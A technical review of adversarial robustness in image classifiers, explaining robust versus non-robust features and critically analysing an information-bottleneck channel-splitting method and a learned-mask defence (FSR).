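# Separating a Neural Network's Representation into Robust and Non-Robust Parts with Information Bottlenecks and Learned Masks

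## What are robust and non-robust features, and what would it mean to separate them inside a network?

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each filter in a convolutional layer slides over the layer's input and produces a grid of numbers, called activations, which are large where the filter's pattern occurs. One filter's grid is a channel, and the C channels that a layer produces for one picture form its feature map. Later layers condense the feature map into a score for each class, and the classifier returns the label of the highest-scoring class.

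In nearly all such networks, someone with access to the weights can cause a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. An influential explanation from 2019 holds that classifiers use both robust features, which still indicate the right class after a slight perturbation, and non-robust features, which predict the class well on ordinary pictures but can indicate the wrong class after a slight perturbation.

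If that is right, we can ask where in the network the two kinds of evidence are. Several methods address this by splitting one layer's feature map into a robust part and a non-robust part, then running each through the head (all the layers after the split). The best known, from *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022), adds noise to each channel and sorts the channels by how much noise they tolerate. Others learn a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies the features.

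### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

Any claim about robustness depends on a limit, usually written ε, on how much the input may change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of this change: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, common for small photographs, lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, so the limit is a convention.

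Four attacks recur in the experiments. They all work on the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, or something close to it. The loss is high when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y of picture x a low probability.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, giving $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$.
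- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the picture back inside the size limit whenever it strays out.
- The CW attacks, named after Carlini and Wagner, search for a very small change that produces a chosen wrong label, with one version for each measure of size.
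- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, and credits the network with a picture only if it withstands all four.

The choice of attack matters because a failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

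Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple argument for why such small changes work. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed.

The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as

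$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack, in practice PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. Standard training drops the maximum and uses clean pictures only. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report a typical exchange on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their standard network got 95.25% of clean test pictures right and 0.0% under attack at an $L_2$ limit of 0.5. Adversarial training gave 90.83% and 70.90%. The lost clean accuracy is what one would expect if adversarial training discourages the use of evidence that is predictive but fragile.

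### Useful and robustly useful features

For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function f from pictures to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. In a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is ρ-useful (for some ρ > 0) if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

It is γ-robustly useful (for some γ > 0) if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

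$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

Because the infimum is inside the expectation, the adversary chooses, for each image, the δ that pushes f furthest in the wrong direction. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. For tasks with more than two classes, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) has f return one number per class and uses the number for the correct class.

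A linear feature can be written as $f(x)=a^\top x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that the robust usefulness of such a feature is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty, which for an $L_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\lVert a\rVert/s$. Suppose $a$ has length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A feature with correlation 0.6, along a direction in which the pictures vary a lot ($s = 2$), has a robust usefulness of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A feature with correlation 0.8, along a direction in which they vary little ($s = 0.5$), has a robust usefulness of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The second feature is the better predictor on clean pictures, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average. If $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1, the two values are 0.55 and 0.6, so both features are robust.

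Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Suppose a new feature combines one part of the robust feature's direction (s = 2) with nine parts of a perpendicular direction that is unrelated to the label and hardly varies (s = 0.1). The mixture still correlates with the label at about 0.55, but its robust usefulness falls to about −1.5. Under the definition, it is a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power comes from a robust one.

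Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only elsewhere. Whether non-robust features exist therefore depends on which functions one considers. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their framework allows Goh's mixtures but replied that their experiments rule out these mixtures as the explanation.

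### The relabelled dataset

Ilyas and colleagues took a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and chose a target class t for each training picture. They used PGD, with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, to perturb the picture until the classifier returned t, then labeled the result t. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

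The network reached 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random. In a second version, every class had a fixed target, the next class in the list. The visible content of these pictures is misleading, because a network that learned from it would label real dogs as the next class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in January 2026 and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

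The fixed-target figure is more reliable, because with random targets PGD can add a weak robust-feature signal that agrees with the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-target data using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set. The same procedure gave 6.81% on the fixed-target data, which is below chance.

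Not all adversarial perturbations carry something learnable, either. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way. When he ran the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network got 2.5% on true labels, compared with 23.7% with ordinary PGD at the same $L_\infty$ limit. So useful non-robust features exist, but they don't cause all adversarial errors.

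*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026) applied the construction to five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five tasks, reaching 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue slides; chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays; chance is 50%). Because the targets were random, the leakage that Goh measured may account for some of the above-chance accuracy.

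The same study also shows why it matters which features a network uses. On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.55% to 76.08% but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 57% and 74% across the five tasks, while the others fell to nearly zero.

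### From functions of the picture to channels

The relabelling experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist, but it does not locate them. Finding them inside a network requires defining what counts as a feature there. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used the activations of the penultimate layer, just before the final scores. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, adjusted an unrelated picture until its penultimate activations matched. Standard training on the resulting pictures gave 85.40% accuracy on clean pictures and 21.85% under attack at the 0.5 limit, compared with 0.0% under attack after standard training on the originals. The layer as a whole evidently carried some robust information.

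That result concerns a whole layer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, narrowed the term to individual units of the penultimate layer. Kim and colleagues use the channels of the last convolutional layer, usually in an adversarially trained network. They write the feature map as a sum, $Z=Z_r+Z_{nr}$, and assign every channel wholly to one part or the other. Using channels partly answers Nakkiran's complaint, because a trained network computes a definite, finite set of them. But it also makes two assumptions that the 2019 definitions do not.

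One assumption is that robustness is a property of single channels. Goh's mixture gives a reason to doubt this, since a channel mixes whatever its filter happened to combine. The choice of channels is also partly arbitrary. If the head begins with a linear operation, we can replace the channels with weighted combinations of them and undo the change in the head's first weights, leaving the network's predictions exactly the same on every picture. The new channels could nevertheless be classified quite differently as robust or non-robust.

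The other assumption is that the channels divide cleanly into two groups, with no important channels in between and no dependence between the groups. The evidence against this is indirect. Springer and colleagues trained networks on fixed-target relabelled data, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on images built to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, accuracy should have been below chance. It was 21.8% to 24.4% on nine-class ImageNet, about twice chance, and 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to, such as a cat's whiskers. A clean division is still possible, because two channels could respond to the same whiskers in different ways,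 but there is less reason to expect one.

A looser version of the assumption appears in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, who posit that the representation splits into a robust and a non-robust subspace, which need not line up with channels. They do not test this directly. They compare standard with adversarially trained networks and find that on roughly 4–5% of ImageNet validation pictures only the adversarially trained one is right, which they put down to misleading non-robust signals. (Two networks trained separately will disagree on some pictures anyway.)

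In a further test, they removed the fine detail from these pictures, which restored the correct label in 31.8% of cases. When they transplanted that detail into other pictures, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of pairs. Because the detail's effect depends so heavily on the rest of the picture, it is hard to assign to a part of the network that works by itself.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

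The channel-noise method does not measure correlation under attack. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

The unit is the bit. Independent variables share 0 bits, and a variable that settles a fair yes-or-no question shares 1 bit with the answer. The information bottleneck looks for a representation Z of the input X that maximises

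$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X).$$

In words: keep what Z reveals about the label Y, and pay a price β for every bit it retains about the input.

Suppose a picture X has only three properties. Its shape is either a cat or a dog, which is also its label Y. Its lighting is either bright or dark, independent of the shape. Its faint texture always matches the shape. The four combinations of shape and lighting are equally likely, so X carries 2 bits of information and Y carries 1.

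| What Z keeps | $I(Z;Y)$ | $I(Z;X)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Texture | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Lighting | 0 | 1 | −β |
| Shape, flipped at random 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53(1 − β) |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is between 0 and 1, the best choice is to drop the lighting and keep one bit about the animal. When β is 0, keeping everything is just as good, and when β is above 1, keeping nothing is best. Random flips lower both terms, which is why added noise can control how much information is kept.

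The bottleneck objective gives shape and texture the same score, even when an adversary can repaint the texture but not the shape, so that only shape is robust. The bottleneck separates relevant from irrelevant information. To connect this to robustness, Kim and colleagues assume that a channel that stays predictive under heavy random noise will also withstand an adversary.

There is some reason to doubt this premise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise added to the pixels, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% with no defence and 17.9% after adversarial training. This result is not conclusive, because the noise was added to pixels rather than to a feature map, but it does mean that the premise needs to be tested separately.

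A useful split would pass such a test, meaning its parts would differ in robustness when someone attacks the network, not only in the quantity the method used to sort them. Each part would also have a known predictive value, which is hard to establish because the objective includes the label Y. A method that fits its noise or mask to a single picture using that picture's correct label can leak the label into the resulting part, making it look more predictive than it is. Finally, different methods applied to the same network should put the same channels in the same part. Otherwise, the split reflects the method at least as much as the network.

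## How does the information-bottleneck method decide which channels are robust?

The method of Kim and colleagues takes a trained network, one picture and its correct label, and classifies each channel of the network's last convolutional layer as robust or non-robust. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the amount of noise in each channel to lower a loss. Channels that end up with a lot of noise count as robust. The classification applies only to that picture, so a channel can count as robust for one photograph of a dog and non-robust for another.

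However, the published loss formula, taken at face value, gives a channel heavy noise only when the noise improves the prediction, so it does not quite reward a channel for tolerating noise.

### The procedure

Kim and colleagues use two networks: VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and WideResNet-28-10, a wider network with shortcut connections. They train both adversarially, using ten-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.03, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs). Then, for each picture X with label Y:

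1. Run the picture up to the last convolutional layer and store the feature map Z. For 32×32 pictures, the usual VGG-16 has 512 channels there on a 2×2 grid, and WideResNet-28-10 has 640 channels on an 8×8 grid.
2. Compute each channel's natural variance $\sigma_{z_k}^2$. The pseudocode handles one picture at a time, so this is presumably the variance over the channel's grid. In VGG-16 that would mean estimating it from four numbers.
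3. Give each channel a noise scale $\sigma_k=\log(1+e^{a_k})$, which is positive whatever the value of $a_k$. Every $a_k$ starts at 0.
4. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε, pass $Z+\sigma\cdot\varepsilon$ through the head, and compute the loss
$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{-\log \hat p(Y\mid Z+\sigma\cdot\varepsilon)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\beta\cdot\underbrace{\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left[\frac1{r_k}+\log r_k-1\right]}_{\text{information penalty}},$$
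where $\hat p(Y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct label, and $r_k=\sigma_k^2/\sigma_{z_k}^2$ is the channel's noise variance divided by its natural variance.
5. Adjust the $a_k$ to lower the loss, draw fresh noise and repeat, for 200 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1.
6. Set the tolerance T to the largest $\sigma_{z_k}^2$ of any channel. Channel k is robust if $\sigma_k^2>T$ and non-robust otherwise. Setting the non-robust channels to zero gives $Z_r$, and setting the robust ones to zero gives $Z_{nr}$.

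The label Y enters at step 4, so the procedure cannot run on a picture whose label is unknown.

The weight β is 0.3 for VGG-16 on all three datasets. For WideResNet-28-10 it is 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on SVHN and 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. Kim and colleagues picked these values from a plot of how accurately each part predicts the class at different values of β. Because they used that accuracy to choose β, it is not an independent check on the split.

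The paper gives reasons for most of the other choices. It splits the last convolutional layer because later layers hold higher-level concepts, and it uses adversarially trained networks because the method did not separate the robust and non-robust parts as intended after standard training. The noise scale is a proxy for the correlation with the label that defines a useful feature. The paper argues that a channel that stays predictive under a lot of noise must be strongly correlated with the label. This is an analogy, since the paper does not derive a noise scale from a correlation. T is meant to be the largest variation that the image itself produces in any channel.

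Kim and colleagues also offer a short mathematical argument. They use a first-order expansion to write the head's output under noise in all channels as its output under noise in the robust channels alone, plus an error term proportional to the noise in the non-robust channels. The error is therefore small if that noise is small. But the threshold only keeps the variance of that noise at or below T, which is as large as the natural variance of the most variable channel. The expansion isn't reliable for noise that large. The argument also covers only random noise, not adversarial perturbations.

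The same three researchers later became more cautious about correlational evidence. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023), Kim, Lee and Ro warn that analysing associations between adversarial examples and labels can produce spurious correlations, and they list non-robust features among the possible confounders.

### Where the loss comes from

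The bottleneck objective, $I(Z;Y)-\beta I(Z;X)$, is usually impossible to compute for a neural network, because both terms depend on probability distributions over all possible feature maps. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each term with a bound that a network can compute.

The bounds rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. For the label term, let q(y|z) be the classifier's own estimate of the label's probability given z. The true conditional distribution p(y|z) is unknown, but its divergence from q cannot be negative, which gives

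$$I(Z;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[\log q(Y\mid Z)\big]+H(Y).$$

H(Y), the uncertainty in the labels themselves, does not depend on the network. Maximising the right-hand side is thus the same as minimising cross-entropy.

For the input term, the exact expression is the average divergence between p(z|x), the distribution of Z for one picture, and p(z), its distribution over all pictures. Alemi and colleagues replace the unknown p(z) with a simple reference distribution r(z):

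$$I(Z;X)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big].$$

Combining the bounds gives a loss equal to cross-entropy plus β times a KL penalty. The inequality holds for any distribution r(z) that is the same for every picture. Alemi and colleagues use a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. *InfoCons* (2025), which applies the bottleneck to three-dimensional point clouds, learns the parameters of r(z) instead.

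Alemi and colleagues train a network with this loss from the start, so it learns both what to encode and how much noise to add. On ImageNet, with β = 0.01, their network kept about 45 bits per image and classified 80.12% correctly. With β = 0, it kept over 10,000 bits per image and classified 78.87% correctly. The noise also shrank towards zero with β, as one would expect if noise only makes classification harder.

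Their networks were also harder to fool. A Carlini–Wagner attack designed to get 30 ImageNet pictures labeled "soccer ball" succeeded on all 30 with an ordinary network but on only 17 with the bottleneck network, which still mislabeled the other 13. This result may not support the premise that tolerance of random noise goes with adversarial robustness, though. On handwritten digits, switching the noise off at test time made no noticeable difference, so the robustness there came from weights learned under the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, add noise to a finished network and learn no new weights.

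### Noise in a network that is already trained

The step from training to diagnosis comes from Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*. Their aim was attribution, which means finding the regions of a picture that a classifier relies on. They take a trained network, insert noise at an intermediate layer, and fit the amount to one picture. If R is an activation at that layer, the head receives

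$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon ,$$

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise ε has the mean and variance that R has over the dataset. At λ = 1 the activation passes through untouched, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it completely. Every activation in the feature map has its own λ, so the result is a map of where information gets through.

The loss is again cross-entropy plus β times a KL penalty, with a reference distribution that uses the dataset's mean and variance. The reference wrongly treats the activations as independent, but this error can only make the penalty overestimate the information. A region with zero penalty therefore passes on no information, and the network can classify the picture without it. The fit starts with almost no noise, at λ ≈ 0.993, and takes ten Adam steps, each averaged over ten noisy copies of the picture.

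Schulz and colleagues also measured how this fitting affects accuracy. ResNet-50, the ImageNet classifier they studied, gets 76.0% of test pictures right without the bottleneck. When they fitted λ to each picture using its correct label, accuracy rose to between 96.3% and 100% for all but the largest β. They then trained a second network to predict λ from the feature maps, without using the test pictures' labels, and accuracy was 76.1% at best. Nearly the whole gain therefore came from using the correct labels. Schulz and colleagues explain that the per-picture fit learns to suppress evidence against the correct class.

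The method of Kim and colleagues also fits its noise to one picture at a time with the correct label, but it differs from its predecessors in several other ways:

| | Alemi and colleagues | Schulz and colleagues, per picture | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fit changes | The network's weights | One λ per activation | One noise scale per channel |
| What the head receives | Learned code plus noise | Activation partly replaced by noise | Full activation plus noise |
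| Centre of the reference | 0 | Mean over the dataset | The picture's own activations |
| Noise at the start | σ ≈ 0.007 (digits) | λ ≈ 0.993 | σ ≈ 0.69 |

The last three rows all affect which channels can pass the threshold.

### What the penalty measures

The analysis from this point on is this report's own, based on the equations and pseudocode that Kim and colleagues published. Co-author Lee links to code for the method from a personal web page, and that code may differ from the pseudocode.

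For a picture X with feature map Z, Kim and colleagues set p(z|x) to a Gaussian with mean Z and variance $\sigma_z^2$. The reference is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$. The means cancel, so the KL divergence reduces to the bracketed formula in the loss. But the reference now depends on the picture, so the proof of the upper bound no longer applies. Such a reference could be set equal to p(z|x), which would make the penalty zero however much Z reveals about X.

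For example, suppose there are only two pictures, equally likely, and a channel has the value −1 for one and +1 for the other. After adding noise with variance 0.04, the noisy value still identifies the picture almost perfectly, so it carries very nearly 1 bit. If the natural variance is also 0.04, the penalty of Kim and colleagues is zero. With a fixed Gaussian reference of mean 0 and variance 1.04, the penalty would be ½ log 26 ≈ 1.63 nats, or 2.35 bits, which is a valid but loose upper bound on the information the channel carries.

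The penalty measures how far each channel's noise variance is from its natural variance. It is zero when the two are equal, and it grows faster when the noise variance is below the natural variance than when it is above. Noise with an eighth of the natural variance gives a penalty of 2.46, while noise with eight times the natural variance gives 0.60. A very large β would make every channel's noise variance equal to its natural variance, whereas in the method of Schulz and colleagues it replaces the whole signal with noise.

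Fitting σ to the picture and its label together also breaks an assumption made by Alemi and colleagues, that Z depends on the label only through the picture and so cannot reveal more about Y than X does. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that one can drop this assumption by working with the lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$ directly. This fixes the mathematics, but the result is still hard to interpret because some of the information about Y may have entered through the fitted noise, which is a form of label leakage.

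### What a channel needs in order to pass

Take a channel with natural variance 0.04, in a picture where the largest natural variance is T = 0.25, and let β be 0.3. To be robust, the channel must end with a noise variance above 0.25. At 0.30, its share of the penalty is

$$0.3\times\tfrac12\left[\frac{0.04}{0.30}+\log\frac{0.30}{0.04}-1\right]\approx 0.17 .$$

At 0.04 the penalty would be zero. The extra noise is therefore worth having only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.17.

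The same holds for every robust channel. T is at least as large as any channel's natural variance, so a channel above T always has more noise than the penalty favours. At a minimum of the loss, something must push the other way, and the only other term is the cross-entropy. In symbols, the slopes have to cancel:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\sigma_k}=-\beta\left(\frac1{\sigma_k}-\frac{\sigma_{z_k}^2}{\sigma_k^3}\right)<0\quad\text{whenever }\sigma_k^2>\sigma_{z_k}^2,$$

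where CE is the cross-entropy averaged over the noise. A little more noise in a robust channel must therefore make the correct label more probable, in the sense that cross-entropy measures. It isn't enough for the channel to tolerate noise. If the head ignores a channel completely, noise there has no effect on the prediction, the penalty alone decides, and the channel settles at its natural variance. The method then calls it non-robust, though no perturbation of that channel could ever cause an error.

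How much a channel has to gain depends on its natural variance and on T. With β = 0.3, the penalty at the threshold is:

| Natural variance | Penalty at T = 0.25 | Penalty at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Channels whose variance is already close to that of the most variable channel need only a small gain to pass the threshold, while low-variance channels need a large one. The threshold therefore favours channels with high natural variance, regardless of what an adversary could do to them.

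That matters more because natural variance depends on the arbitrary units in which a channel is expressed. In VGG-16, we could multiply a channel by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, and the network would give exactly the same output for every picture. But the channel's natural variance would rise a hundredfold, for example from 0.04 to 4, which would raise T from 0.25 to 4. Every other channel would then be subject to the penalties in the right-hand column, and some could switch from robust to non-robust without any change in what the network computes. Comparing each channel's noise with its own natural variance would avoid this, since both scale together.

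The loss also limits how many channels can count as robust. When the loss is at its minimum, reducing the noise in all the robust channels to their natural variances cannot lower it further, so the penalty saved by this reduction is at most the cross-entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose the remaining cross-entropy is 0.105, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 90%. A robust channel with natural variance 0.04 would contribute at least 0.15 to the penalty saved, so no such channel can be robust for that picture. Even if the head were reduced to guessing among ten classes, with a cross-entropy of 2.3, at most 15 such channels out of the 512 in VGG-16 could be robust. On confidently classified pictures, most robust channels would therefore need natural variances close to T, which anyone with the fitted values could check.

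### Why noise cannot help a linear head

Whether noise can lower the cross-entropy at all depends on the head. Suppose the head is linear, meaning that each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the scores are $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and the correct class is y, the cross-entropy is

$$-s_y+\log\sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

This function is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average. The noise has mean zero, so the average noisy activation is just the original activation, and

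$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(Z+\sigma\cdot\varepsilon)\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{CE}(Z).$$

More noise is also never better than less. Noise with variance 0.30 is the same as noise with variance 0.04 plus independent noise with variance 0.26, so Jensen's inequality applies again to the added noise. This holds even when the other channels are noisy, because the argument works for each fixed value of their noise.

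With a linear head, the cross-entropy lowers each channel's noise variance or leaves it unchanged, and the penalty moves it towards the natural variance. The loss is therefore lowest when the noise variance is at or below the natural variance, which is never above T, so no channel can be robust. The robust part would be zero everywhere, and the head would return the same class for every picture.

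Alemi and colleagues derive that noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ in one channel raises the cross-entropy by about $\tfrac12\sigma_k^2 v_k$, where $v_k$ is the variance of the channel's weights across the classes, with each class counted in proportion to its predicted probability. Suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the channel's weights for them differ by 1. Then $v_k$ is 0.09, and increasing the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.30 adds only about 0.012 to the cross-entropy. Balancing this effect against the penalty gives a fitted variance of 0.0395, just under the natural 0.04.

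The noise in this example does hardly any harm, so the channel is robust in Kim and colleagues' sense, yet it stays far below the threshold. The ratio of fitted to natural variance still ranks channels by how much harm noise would do, but the threshold discards that ranking.

### Where robust channels could come from

The robust parts that Kim and colleagues report predict the correct class almost perfectly, so they cannot be empty. The assumptions of the linear case must therefore not hold, or the fit must stop before reaching its minimum.

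The most likely explanation is a nonlinearity after the noise. Both networks normally apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, between the last convolution and the final scores. If the noise enters before the ReLU, the ReLU can remove the negative half of the noise and keep the positive half, which raises the channel's average output. When an activation is 0, for example, noise of scale σ raises the average output from 0 to about 0.40σ. This increase helps classification if a higher output from that channel favors the correct class.

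Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's score is 2 below the other's. A channel has an activation of 0 before the ReLU, and each unit of its output raises the correct class's score relative to the other's by 3. Increasing the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.30 lowers the expected cross-entropy from about 1.93 to about 1.66. This saving of about 0.26 exceeds the penalty of 0.17, and the best variance is above 1, so the method classifies the channel as robust.

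The channel in this example passes because noise in it acts as extra evidence for the supplied label, not because it resists an adversary. If the other label were supplied, the same noise would be harmful, and a channel pointing to the other class would pass instead. The split would then partly reflect which channels the head connects with the supplied label. Noise added before a ReLU can create evidence for that label here, whereas the noise in Schulz and colleagues' method can erase evidence against it.

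The layers after the ReLU also matter. WideResNet-28-10 averages each channel over its 8×8 grid. If every grid position gets its own noise, most of the randomness averages out and the upward shift remains, so the noise acts much like a constant added to the channel. VGG-16 usually takes the largest value in each 2×2 block, which makes the shift even larger. With all four activations at 0, the average output would be about 1.05σ. If the noise enters WideResNet after the ReLU instead, only averaging and a weighted sum remain, so the head is linear and no channel can pass.

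The formula gives some evidence about where the noise is added. After a ReLU, many channels are typically zero over the whole grid for a given picture, which would make their natural variance zero and the logarithm in the penalty infinite. The code must therefore either read the features before the ReLU or guard against zero variance in some way that the pseudocode omits.

Unfinished optimisation is another possible source of error. Each $a_k$ starts at 0, so each noise scale starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69 and each noise variance at 0.48. If T is below 0.48, as in the example, every channel starts on the robust side and stays there unless the fit moves it. The methods of Schulz and colleagues and, on digits, of Alemi and colleagues start with almost no noise, so stopping those fits early would cause the opposite error.

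Still, 200 steps should be enough for most channels under the published loss. When the gradient is steady, an Adam step changes $a_k$ by up to about 0.1, and five such steps reduce the noise variance from 0.48 to 0.25. Fresh noise at every step makes the gradient erratic and slows Adam, but the penalty always pushes in the same direction. Random fluctuation is more likely to matter for a channel whose natural variance is close to T, because its best noise variance is also close to T and the last few steps can leave the noise variance on either side of T.

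The remaining possibility is that the code computes the penalty differently from the published formula, which sums it over all channels. If the code instead averages over the 512 channels of VGG-16, the penalty of 0.17 in the worked example shrinks to about 0.0003, and the amount of noise each channel gets depends almost entirely on the cross-entropy.

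## How does a network learn a mask that separates the two parts?

Instead of fitting noise to each picture, one can train a small network once, so that it can divide the feature map of any picture in a single pass. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, built a defence around such a network. (This is Woo Jae Kim. The bottleneck method is by Junho Kim, with Lee and Ro.)

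Kim, Cho and colleagues' module, FSR, sits between two layers of a classifier. It scores every activation, splits the feature map into a robust part $f^+$ and a non-robust part $f^-$, corrects $f^-$, and passes the sum of $f^+$ and the corrected $f^-$ to the head. Earlier defences of this kind suppress the features they classify as non-robust. *CIFS* (2021), for instance, found that adversarial training raises some channels' activations on attacked images and suppresses others, so it adjusts whole channels. Kim, Cho and colleagues object that suppression loses useful information, since Ilyas and colleagues had shown that a network can learn the class from non-robust features.

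### From scores to a nearly binary mask

FSR's first component, the Separation Net, has three convolutional layers. It takes the feature map f and returns a score r for each activation. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections, the module goes after the last block. For 32×32 images, the feature map there usually has 512 channels on a 4×4 grid, so the Separation Net returns 8,192 scores. The bottleneck method would fit 512 noise scales to the same feature map.

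The simplest mask would be 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise, but this step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so training has no gradient to follow. Attacks such as PGD also follow gradients, so a hard step can make them fail without making the network more robust. This problem is called gradient masking.

FSR therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, designed as a smooth stand-in for a random choice between categories. Let $q=1/(1+e^{-r})$, which turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The mask value is

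$$m=\frac{e^{(\log q+g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log q+g_1)/\tau}+e^{(\log(1-q)+g_2)/\tau}},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ, here 0.1, controls how sharp the choice is. Since $\log q-\log(1-q)=r$, the formula simplifies to

$$m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r+g_1-g_2)/\tau}} .$$

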